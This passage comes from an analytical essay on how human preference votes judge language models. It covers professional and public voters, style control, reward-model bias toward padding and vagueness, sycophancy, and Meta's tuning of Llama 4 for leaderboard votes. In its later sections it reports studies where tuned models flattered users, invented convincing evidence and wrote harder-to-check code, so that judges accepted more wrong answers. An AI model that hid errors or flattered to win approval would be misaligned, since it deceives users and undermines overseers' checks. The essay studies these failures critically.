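This comes to about 2 percentage points. For example, one profession might choose an answer 52% of the time when voters as a whole choose it 50% of the time. With topic held fixed, the difference is about 1.5 points. These are averages over all professions and all kinds of prompt, including many everyday questions, so the difference could be much larger on, say, lawyers' questions about contracts.

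About half of the apparent effect of profession came from people in different jobs asking about different subjects. The likelihood ratio exceeded its chance level by 184 before Gu and colleagues controlled for topic and by 96 afterwards.

Even within a topic, professionals ask different things. They wrote 11% of the health questions in Scale's data, but 24% of those about surgery and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. They also ask harder questions in their own fields, where 61% of medical professionals' prompts and 51% of legal professionals' prompts were highly difficult, a much higher share than for other users. The analysis held topic fixed, but Gu and colleagues don't report that it also held difficulty fixed, so some of the remaining 1.5 points may come from harder questions.

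The clearest difference was in coding. In Gu and colleagues' analysis of 32,535 coding comparisons, all four Claude 4.5 entries scored much higher with software engineers than with everyone else. Difficulty is a weaker explanation here, because engineers' questions were only a little harder than other people's. But the type of work still differed, since engineers wrote half of the prompts about running large server systems and only 19% of those about building AI models. The four entries are also two models, each with and without extended reasoning, so they provide fewer than four independent confirmations.

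The same family also did better on Arena's expert prompts, where the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 57 points. Claude 4.5 therefore does better on specialists' work at two sites with different voters. The votes don't show why, so we can't tell whether engineers found its code more correct or just better laid out.

### The same answers, judged by different people

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) came closer to the cleanest test. Wu and Aji chose 40 general questions and had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each. Some answers were about 100 words long and others about 50, and some contained deliberate factual errors or poor English. A group of 377 crowd workers judged 5,280 pairs of answers. Another 20 people, all with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the same pairs.

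| Overall score | Crowd workers | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The crowd preferred a longer answer with several major errors to a short correct one, while the graduates preferred the short correct one. When Wu and Aji asked for a separate rating of accuracy in a further round, the crowd scored short answers with major errors at 955 and short correct answers at 963, which means the correct answer would win only 51% of the time. Some of the errors were obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress.

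When the graduates rated helpfulness by itself, they scored correct answers higher at 100 words than at 50, by 1208 points to 979. The crowd's gap was much smaller, at 1045 to 983. But a 100-word answer is hardly padded, and cutting it to 50 may have removed something useful. In their overall judgements, the graduates showed less bias towards length than any other group of judges, including GPT-4.

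Wu and Aji call the graduates experts, but they deliberately left out questions that need specialist knowledge. The experiment therefore compares more careful readers with less careful ones, not professionals with the public. The graduates' scores are also imprecise, because some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of their comparisons.

Even so, the result suggests that professionals' votes could also differ because professionals spot more errors. The crowd workers failed to notice that the advice about stress was false, but they presumably didn't want false advice. If spotting errors is the main reason professionals vote differently, they want what the public would want if it could check the answers, and a single default that put correctness first would suit both groups. Separate defaults would be needed only for differences that remain when everyone knows which answer is right.

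### What clinicians prefer

Some professionals have also explained their votes. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a voting site for clinicians and verified the licences of those in the United States. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models, using questions they wrote themselves. They gave reasons for 153 of these votes.

Depth and detail accounted for about a third of the reasons given, accuracy for about a fifth, and references for about a tenth. Accuracy ranked second in the results, although the abstract also puts clarity of presentation ahead of it. The reasons varied by task, with depth making up 75% of them for clinical documentation and presentation making up 60% for explanations meant for patients.

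These counts don't show that clinicians care more about detail than correctness, because when both answers are right, clinicians can't choose between them on accuracy. The categories also overlap. The language model that sorted the comments filed praise for instructions that allowed for a patient's psoriasis under detail, but a doctor might call that clinical judgement. Clinicians were blunt about the errors they did see. One pointed out a reference that did not exist, and another rejected both readings of a brain-tissue image and named the correct diagnosis.

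Little of this evidence favours brevity. One clinician found an answer "a bit unwieldy" and wanted a few words on cardiac causes instead. The answers that clinicians chose were generally longer than those they rejected, with medians of 4,386 and 3,804 characters. But length did not significantly predict their choices once Wu and colleagues controlled for the models and other features of style, so clinicians probably weren't rewarding length itself.

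But both of those medians are long, at roughly 600 or 700 words. Clinicians chose between the models' default answers, which were rarely, if ever, as short as three sentences. Their votes therefore show which long answers they prefer, but not whether they would have preferred a short one.

Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers. Reading both answers in full would take about five minutes, and only about a tenth of the clinicians spent that long. Many must have been skimming, which makes it easier to notice that an answer covers many points than to check that it gives the correct dose. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may have favoured persuasive but incorrect answers. But busy doctors would also skim in practice, so a layout that makes the important line easy to find is a real benefit.

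There is even less evidence on whether professionals want criticism. Clinicians on MedArena mostly ask for facts, treatments, diagnoses or documents. Asking for faults in their own plans, as the engineer did with her bracket, is a different kind of task, and votes on answers about drug dosing are weak evidence of how people take criticism of their work. In one of LMArena's sample expert prompts, a user does take a correction well. The user suggests that all organisms have exactly three kinds of ribosomal RNA, then accepts that eukaryotes have four and asks a better question. But this is only one conversation, and the user had no personal stake in the fact.

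For law, Scale's data show what professionals ask for but not which qualities they like in an answer. Drafting, summarising and other work on text made up 32% of legal and policy professionals' use, and refining existing text was the most common task of this kind. Software engineers, by contrast, used models mostly to solve problems, which accounted for 71% of their prompts. A lawyer may want no commentary when polishing a motion but a long list of objections the day before a hearing. Preferences for length and tone may depend more on the task than on the profession.

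### Difficulty, ability and habit

Harder prompts can separate two models even if everyone has the same taste. Suppose that all voters pick the correct answer 80% of the time when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise choose at random. On ordinary prompts, both models are right 95% of the time, so each wins half the votes. On expert prompts, one model is right 90% of the time and the other 40%, and their mistakes are independent. The better model alone is right on 54% of these prompts and the worse one alone on 4%, which gives the better model

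0.54 × 0.8 + 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.65

of the votes. That is the same 65% that Opus 4.5 would win against Grok 4.1 on expert prompts. The accuracy figures are invented, but they show that a gap of this size doesn't require experts to want anything different.

Several findings fit this explanation. Among the top 30 models, scores spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with 56 on random samples of all prompts matched for number of votes. They spanned 66 on samples from a broader category of hard prompts, which need not look expert, so difficulty alone spreads the models out, though not as far. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost 9. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the same pattern for Claude models, whose reasoning versions beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts but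 had little advantage on easy ones. Jung and colleagues also found shifts between types of prompt on Arena that fit this explanation.

Newer models also tend to do better on expert prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gained 14 to 35 points, while the GPT-4 family lost 13 to 39. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards, but the newer models' greater ability would produce them too. Tests that don't depend on votes could help distinguish these explanations. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, scores models against written criteria on 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. If a model did much better with professional voters than with the public but no better on such criteria, taste would become the more likely explanation.

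Reasoning ability does not fully explain which models professionals prefer. Opus 4.5 gained 85 points on expert prompts without extended reasoning and only about 52 with it. Some of that difference may be noise, because expert scores rest on fewer votes. In the first expert ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a margin of error of 36 points. The clinicians are a stronger exception, because they scored GPT-4o 122 points above o1, a model built to reason before it answers.

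GPT-4o also did well on Arena's medical prompts, despite its losses on expert prompts overall. Mathematics is the second most common field among expert prompts, so those losses may reflect mathematicians' questions more than those of professionals in general. A default model tuned to all expert votes could move away from the answers clinicians prefer.

The voters are also unusual. MedArena's clinicians signed up to compare AI models, which doctors who distrust such tools probably would not do. Scale AI says it can verify each voter's profession, but its voters belong to its own network of contributors. Voting is unpaid, and a product manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes free access to expensive models as the perk. The median voter is 31, and 57% hold a graduate or professional degree. Even the "public" in Scale's comparisons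 is highly educated, so the gap between professionals and typical users could be larger than the one Gu and colleagues measured. The results are not dominated by a few enthusiasts, though, since people with fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the total.

The model a voter usually uses may also affect their preference. On Scale's platform, one of the two answers always comes from the model the user was already talking to. Scale AI adjusts for this, but applies the same correction to every voter. When Arena began running comparisons inside ongoing chats, it found that a model had an advantage if the earlier answers came from a model by the same developer. If Scale's engineers already did most of their coding with Claude, they may have preferred Claude 4.5 partly because its answers fit better with the conversation so far.

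## How much of a preference vote is about length, format and tone

Style control tries to separate the appeal of an answer's content from that of its presentation by estimating how much presentation sways voters, then working out how the models would rank if all their answers looked alike. The research group LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena at the time, introduced the adjustment in *Does style matter?* (2024) to explain why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high there and Claude so low.

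### Holding style fixed

Chatbot Arena's ordinary ranking explains each vote by the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds the difference in style between the two answers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w × d))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, d measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and w is the weight that voters give to length. LMSYS added similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Voters compare the same two models many times, and the gap in length varies, so the regression can estimate w separately from a and b. Ranking the models by strength alone then compares them as if their answers had the same length and formatting.

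The length difference is measured relative to the two answers' combined length: (length A − length B) / (length A + length B). If one answer has 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the other has 20, the result is 0.33, but for 520 tokens against 500 it is only 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled all the differences to make the weights comparable. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with emojis and tone included.

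| Weight in the vote | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a typical advantage in length raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale. A typical advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%. But formatting may matter more than this, because long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111.

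The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Opus had apparently lost more votes to plain formatting than to brevity, since it reached 8th when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting and 14th when LMSYS adjusted only for length. A version of GPT-4o stayed first throughout. Refusals, which the adjustment does not cover, also contributed to GPT-4o-mini's success. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviewed its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

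Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model sort answers into five classes by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Other differences between the answers probably explain much of this, because once the regression held length, formatting and the models fixed, the weights for tone were small, from −0.043 for negative answers to 0.029 for very positive ones. Grok 3 fell in the adjusted ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

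The classifier's instructions described neutral answers as calm and factual, and negative ones as mildly critical or dismissive. The short review of the engineer's bracket would probably count as neutral or negative, and voters slightly penalized both. But the analysis did not separate users who had asked for criticism from those who had not. Very negative answers even beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had made requests such as "Roast me".

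Scale AI found a similar pattern among its own contributors. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

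### Padding and content

These results are all observational, as LMSYS acknowledges. An answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, which could also make it better. The weight on length then includes some credit for the explanation, and style control removes that credit from the model's score. The weight is also the same for everyone, although length did not significantly predict the choices of MedArena's clinicians. It also implies that a longer answer always does better, but *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that ratings rose with length only until repetition became a problem.

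An experiment can add length without adding content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four open reward models scored pairs made the same way.

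People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, but the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For technical jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. Removing ties left about 90 pairs per feature, so the figures for people could be off by eight to ten points, much less than these gaps.

Most people therefore prefer the shorter answer when the extra words are padding. Arena's voters were probably rewarding the additional content in longer answers, or taking length as a sign of it. A reward model trained on such votes can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra length is padding. If so, much of the padding in assistants' answers comes from the reward model's errors in predicting what people like, and a better reward model could reduce it without going against anyone's preferences.

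However, the reward models preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They also favoured flattery no more often than people did, although they disagreed with people on about 40% of the individual pairs. These pairs tested only a flattering manner, whereas Shapira and colleagues found a reward tilt towards endorsing false beliefs.

Commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a judge model could therefore make an assistant more flattering than its users want. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) found that judge models' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

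The jargon result may not apply to professionals. The raters were members of the public, and GPT-4o wrote the plainer version for readers without expertise. An engineer might well prefer a paragraph that uses the word "resonance" to one that avoids it.

The result for vagueness is more relevant, because three of the researchers judged answers to questions about their own field, language processing. The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, and their rankings differed from the researchers' more than half the time. In one case, they scored an answer that listed eight broad topics with little detail above one that explained how the methods worked. The researchers designed the test, so they were not neutral, but they could tell whether an answer contained anything specific.

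Bharadwaj and colleagues then gave the reward models 1,500 further training examples in which the rejected answer was padded, vague or full of jargon. Afterwards the models chose the longer answer 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%, and the vaguer answer 38.5% of the time, down from 61%. Their average score on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%. But their choices on length differed from people's nearly as often as before, so they had barely improved at identifying when the longer answer was better.

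Such biases are also easy to introduce by accident. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) reports that biasing less than 1% of the data towards particular formats was enough to produce a significant bias.

### Confident answers

A confident tone can also make an answer look more accurate. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers to check the answers using Google or Wikipedia and mark factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves.

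| Answers with factual errors, according to | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious answers | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary answers | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive answers | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers knew what they were testing, which may have biased them, and each of their percentages is based on only about 60 answers, so the true error rates are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. But the crowd workers misjudged the assertive answers by too much for these problems to explain easily.

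More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, while factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. People may sound more certain when they have a good answer, and models may too. But Llama 2, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of rated quality. Because the two models differed in other ways, Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that such training makes models more assertive.

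A professional needs an assistant's confidence to be well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the assistant is right. If an assistant marks 100 answers as "90% sure", 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the assistant is overconfident, and an engineer who relies on those answers without checking will accept 30 errors when she expected 10.

These crowd workers noticed fewer of the confident mistakes than of the hesitant ones. If raters do the same during preference tuning, they reward a model for sounding sure whether or not it is right. Tuning could preserve calibration if raters marked down confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. The effect also depends on what developers ask raters to reward, as InstructGPT's hedging suggested.

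Later evidence on models' confidence does not isolate the effect of preference tuning. The firmness Yao and colleagues measured, for example, came from training that also taught the model to imitate example answers. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments suggest that an assistant's stated confidence may be wrong even when the model contains a better estimate. A developer could correct this by training the model to report that estimate, without improving its knowledge.

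### Building a model to win votes

Developers who know what voters like can tune a model to suit those preferences. Meta did this for the launch of Llama 4 in April 2025. The programmer Willison quoted Meta's announcement, which gave an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but users found that the public release lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style.

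LMArena published over 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The Decoder reported that the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. The emojis probably won few votes, since their weight in the 2025 analysis was close to zero. Length and a cheerful tone more likely explain the votes, and the model fell in the ranking when Chen, Chiang and colleagues adjusted for style and tone. The public version later ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, according to AIChief's *Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick AI Falls Behind Rivals in Benchmark*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

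The rules did not specifically prohibit customised models, as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the public version to its site and said it was updating its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible, according to a statement that Willison reproduced.

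*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing the best is another form of best-of-N selection, and it can raise a score through luck as well as through appeal to voters.

To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. With errors of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and this wider gap may partly reflect a real difference in appeal. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

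LMArena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. If that score comes from fresh votes, luck should affect it much less. But the developer still chose the variant that voters liked most, which may not be the most accurate one. Willison objected that LMArena had ignored the incentive to test dozens of models and release the winner.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that testing ten variants could raise the best score by about 100 points, but elsewhere it puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the figures behind the 100-point claim are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. The Decoder reported that LMArena was considering some of the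 paper's proposals, such as a fairer way of choosing which models voters see.

Developers can also raise a model's score on Arena-style prompts by training it on the site's data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Some of this gain may be useful, since the model learned to handle requests that people actually make. But a professional who chooses a model by its rank could easily overestimate how much it will help with different work.

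### Reading time and lost substance

Padding most obviously wastes time for someone who wants a short answer. If half of a 500-word answer is padding, reading the extra 250 words takes about a minute. An engineer who reads 20 such answers a day loses about 20 minutes.

Voters' preference for longer answers should rarely make a clearly better short answer lose. Suppose a short answer would win 70% of votes against a rival of the same length. With the 2024 weight on length, it would still win about 65% against a rival that was longer by a typical amount. If a model initially wrote each answer half the time, ideal tuning with β at 0.25 would make it write the short one 92% of the time. If the two answers were equally good apart from length, the same tuning would make it write the longer one 73% of the time. On these figures, length bias mostly wastes users' time, because it has the most influence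 when the answers are otherwise similar.

Professionals could lose more substance in practice, because reward models overrate padding and also favour vagueness. GPT-4o had instructions to keep the specific answers about as long as the vague ones, so a reader who got the vague version would have lost detail without saving time. Misplaced confidence adds few words, but can stop a reader from checking a wrong answer. None of these studies measured how much time professionals lost or what they missed, so the balance between the two losses is unknown.

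Professionals can often save reading time by asking for a shorter answer, but this may not supply missing substance. If the assistant never worked out the bracket's natural frequency, an engineer who asked for three sentences would get a shorter review that still left out the resonance.

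## Whether people can tell a better answer from a more pleasing one

Preference tuning will correct errors and flattery if users notice them and mark them down, but if users don't notice, their ratings reward whatever else they like about an answer. Much of the dispute between the four views therefore depends on how well people can judge answers.

Tuning can improve accuracy even when raters miss some errors. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, 20% contain an error that raters notice, and 10% contain an error that they miss. If tuning removes every answer that raters reject, 87.5% of the remaining answers are right. But raters approve of all the remaining answers, including the 12.5% that are wrong, so their ratings can't improve the model any further. The outcome is worse if hiding an error is easier to learn than fixing it. The model could then learn to hide every error that raters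 used to notice, which would raise approval from 80% to 100% while accuracy stayed at 70%.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People seem poor at noticing when an assistant flatters them about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. These included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, chosen because the top comment said they had. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time. In an example Cheng gave NPR (KIOS, *AI's a suck up*), someone had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. Forum members thought this was wrong, but the models replied, for instance, that leaving it on a tree's branches was perfectly reasonable.

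In the version of the study that *Science* published in March 2026, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did on general advice and Reddit posts, according to Stanford University (2026). The 2,405 participants in the experiments rated affirming answers as better and more trustworthy, The Indian Express reported. The same answers made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict.

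The 2025 preprint describes two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict posted on a forum, where members had blamed the poster, then read an answer that either defended or criticised the poster. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

| Effect of the affirming answer, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
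|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answer | +9% | +9% |
| Intention to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, affirming answers were rated 0.46 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale. This difference is modest, but tuning could turn it into a larger difference in how often a model affirms. The reported margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so a random person in the affirming group would give a higher rating than a random person in the other group roughly 59% of the time. If a model began by affirming and criticising equally often, ideal tuning on a 59% preference with β at 0.25 would make it affirm about 80% of the time.

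Participants also did not recognise the flattery. They called the affirming model "objective" and "fair", and mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to a critical model. The effects did not vary significantly with personality or attitudes to AI. They persisted whether people believed the advice came from a human or a machine, according to The Indian Express.

However, the critical model in the second experiment was told to treat the user's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", which is harsher than a balanced answer. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of harshness. Isley and colleagues found that people preferred more tactful criticism even when the verdict stayed the same. Each participant in the experiments also saw only one kind of answer, as users do when they rate a response with a thumbs button, so the results don't show which kind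 they would have chosen side by side.

Personal conflicts also differ from most professional questions. The engineer can calculate whether her bracket will resonate, but no calculation can settle who was at fault in an argument. Still, participants who discussed their own conflicts were not protected by knowing more about what had happened than anyone else. The engineer also knows her design better than anyone and wants it to be sound, so her knowledge may not protect her either.

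### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two models on questions with known answers. Both models have 7 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs.

The 35 people who judged the answers to reading questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges had to decide whether each answer was correct and earned more when they got it right, so they were trying to catch mistakes, which ordinary voters may not be.

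Wen and colleagues tuned one version of the reading model with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward predicted the judges' verdicts almost as well as one judge's verdicts predicted another's.

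| | Reading, tuned on Arena votes | Reading, tuned on judgements of arguments | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong, before and after tuning | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after tuning | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

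The models' accuracy barely changed. In programming, judges' approvals and errors each rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have been mistakes. For one version of the reading model, the judges did worse than chance.

Reduced effort does not explain why the judges did worse, since they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was tuned, so a few gullible judges do not account for the result either.

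The judges' comments help explain what changed. Before tuning, the reading model sometimes argued for one option and ended up defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After tuning, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. The tuned programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges relied more on their own tests. For one problem, its program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untuned model's program failed the first test the judge tried but passed 58.3% of the full set.

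Wen and colleagues also trained both models directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than under the other rewards. But judges' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, judges were often unsure about this version's answers, because its training had done nothing to improve its explanations.

This experiment is better evidence about the judges than about today's assistants, whose developers also reward correctness. The programming model was never trained on human ratings, and an easy test is a poor training target for any model. Still, the judges had relevant skills and a financial reason to find mistakes, and they missed many. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment likewise did not rate the misleading chatbot lower until they learned the outcome.

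### What people like and what helps them

People may also prefer a style of answer that helps them less. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. Participants could request a hint, which came in one of eight styles, and then change their verdict. They learned straight away whether each final verdict was correct, and ranked the styles at the end.

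Participants' favourite style surrounded the relevant information with loosely related facts. The researchers had designed it as a distraction, but participants found it quick and uncomplicated. It raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points but ranked third in preference.

The exact ranking is less certain than this suggests. Sabouri and colleagues elsewhere credit the largest gain to hints that simply stated the key fact, but those hints were not the favourite style either. They also found no statistically significant difference in preference among the four middle styles, which included the step-by-step explanations and the plain statements.

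Participants ranked the deliberately misleading hint style near the bottom, and one complained that it justified the wrong answer. But they liked a style that left out or altered the most important fact about as much as the one that stated it, and rated both among the easiest to understand. For the claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth US president, for example, the hint that left out the key fact gave the dates of his presidency but not that he was the eighth president.

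The experiment is too small to show how much each style helps. Each style was tested on only five claims of its own, so some styles may have had easier claims. Since 26 of the 40 claims were false, a hint that merely made people suspicious could also raise accuracy. Participants would have struggled to notice which style helped them most, because a difference of 11 percentage points is about half a claim in five. But their confidence rose under every style, including those that did not significantly improve accuracy.

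Telling people what to look for does not fully solve the problem. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied in its default manner, as a friend, and as a therapist. It was more likely to endorse the poster's interpretation of events when replying as a friend, and it offered other interpretations more often when replying as a therapist.

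Two experts with clinical training and 94 lay raters judged how far each reply comforted the poster, offered a new perspective or endorsed the poster's view. The experts agreed with each other far more than the lay raters did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement was 0.80 for comfort, 0.69 for new perspectives and 0.40 for endorsement. Chi and colleagues measured the lay raters' agreement with a similar statistic and found it was below 0.3 for comfort and for new perspectives, and 0.08 for endorsement. Majority votes among the lay raters identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had found.

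The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Tuning on these ratings would therefore do little to encourage or prevent endorsement of users' views. If some other part of training made the model endorse those views more often, the developer would not see the change in the helpfulness ratings.

The experts' advantage on endorsement may also be smaller than it appears from the headline figures. Their agreement score of 0.40 comes from only 60 replies, and the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.04 and 0.64. When Chi and colleagues averaged the ratings for each reply, agreement between the lay and expert averages was 0.41, about the same as agreement among the experts. Averaging cancels some individual mistakes, so this comparison favours the lay raters, but it suggests that several of them together can notice some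 of what an expert notices. An endorsing reply can also be appropriate, for instance when someone has treated the poster unfairly, so spotting endorsement is only part of judging whether a reply is good.

### Knowing the subject and having time to check

A rater catches an error only if she checks for it and would recognise it, so expertise helps only if she has time to check. Suppose an expert would recognise 90% of errors but checks only one answer in five, while a novice would recognise 30% but checks every answer. The expert would catch 18% of errors and the novice 30%.

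The judges in Wen and colleagues' study probably lacked time more than knowledge. A typical passage was about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so a judge reading 250 words a minute could read only a fifth of it in the three minutes allowed. Groups of three to five people had established the correct answers to the same questions without a time limit, so ordinary readers could find the answers if they had long enough. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the judges' ability, so they could not measure how much each contributed.

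The programmers had more time and could run the code, but their checks were shallow. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, while the full set averaged 34 tests per problem. When the tuned model misled the programmers, they mostly reported 75% confidence that a program was correct, while the readers were more often completely certain. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard the problems were and so hesitated to call any program free of bugs. Such caution is useful if it leads a programmer to test the code again before using it.

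Giving raters unlimited time may not be enough to fix training. One of the two reward models for the reading task learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit. When a model was tuned against it, the share of wrong answers that the timed judges accepted still rose by 24 points. The untimed raters may also have missed errors, or the reward model may have learned their judgements imperfectly. Either way, a developer who pays for slower ratings still has to check what the reward model learns from them.

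MedArena's clinicians had specialist knowledge but spent little time on their judgments. GDPval's professionals had both knowledge and time, and still often disagreed. The master's graduates who caught more errors than crowd workers in 2023 didn't need specialist knowledge to do so, which suggests that careful reading accounts for part of what looks like expertise.

Whether knowledge or time matters more for catching an error probably depends on the error. Almost anyone can check whether a cited article exists, given a few minutes. But only someone who knows about vibration would notice that a review of a bracket never mentions natural frequency, and she might notice it at a glance. An expert in a hurry may be better at spotting important omissions than at catching invented details, and the reverse may be true of a patient novice.

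Researchers could test this by showing engineers and lay people the same pairs of reviews. Some in each group would have one minute and the others an hour. The test should record which errors people find and which review they choose, because a rater might notice a minor error and still reasonably prefer the review that contains it. None of the experiments described here varied both expertise and time in this way.

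### Whether repeated use would help

A professional who uses an assistant every day will learn of some of its mistakes, and might come to prefer a more accurate assistant even if she liked a flattering one at first. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues followed people long enough to find out whether this happens. Sabouri and colleagues gave participants immediate feedback, but their experiment lasted about an hour and did not test specialists in their own fields.

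Simple arithmetic suggests that learning from outcomes could be slow. Suppose one assistant is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and the engineer learns whether each answer was right. After ten answers from each, the better assistant has more correct answers only about 62% of the time. For it to be ahead 95% of the time, she would need about

(1.645 / 0.1)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 70

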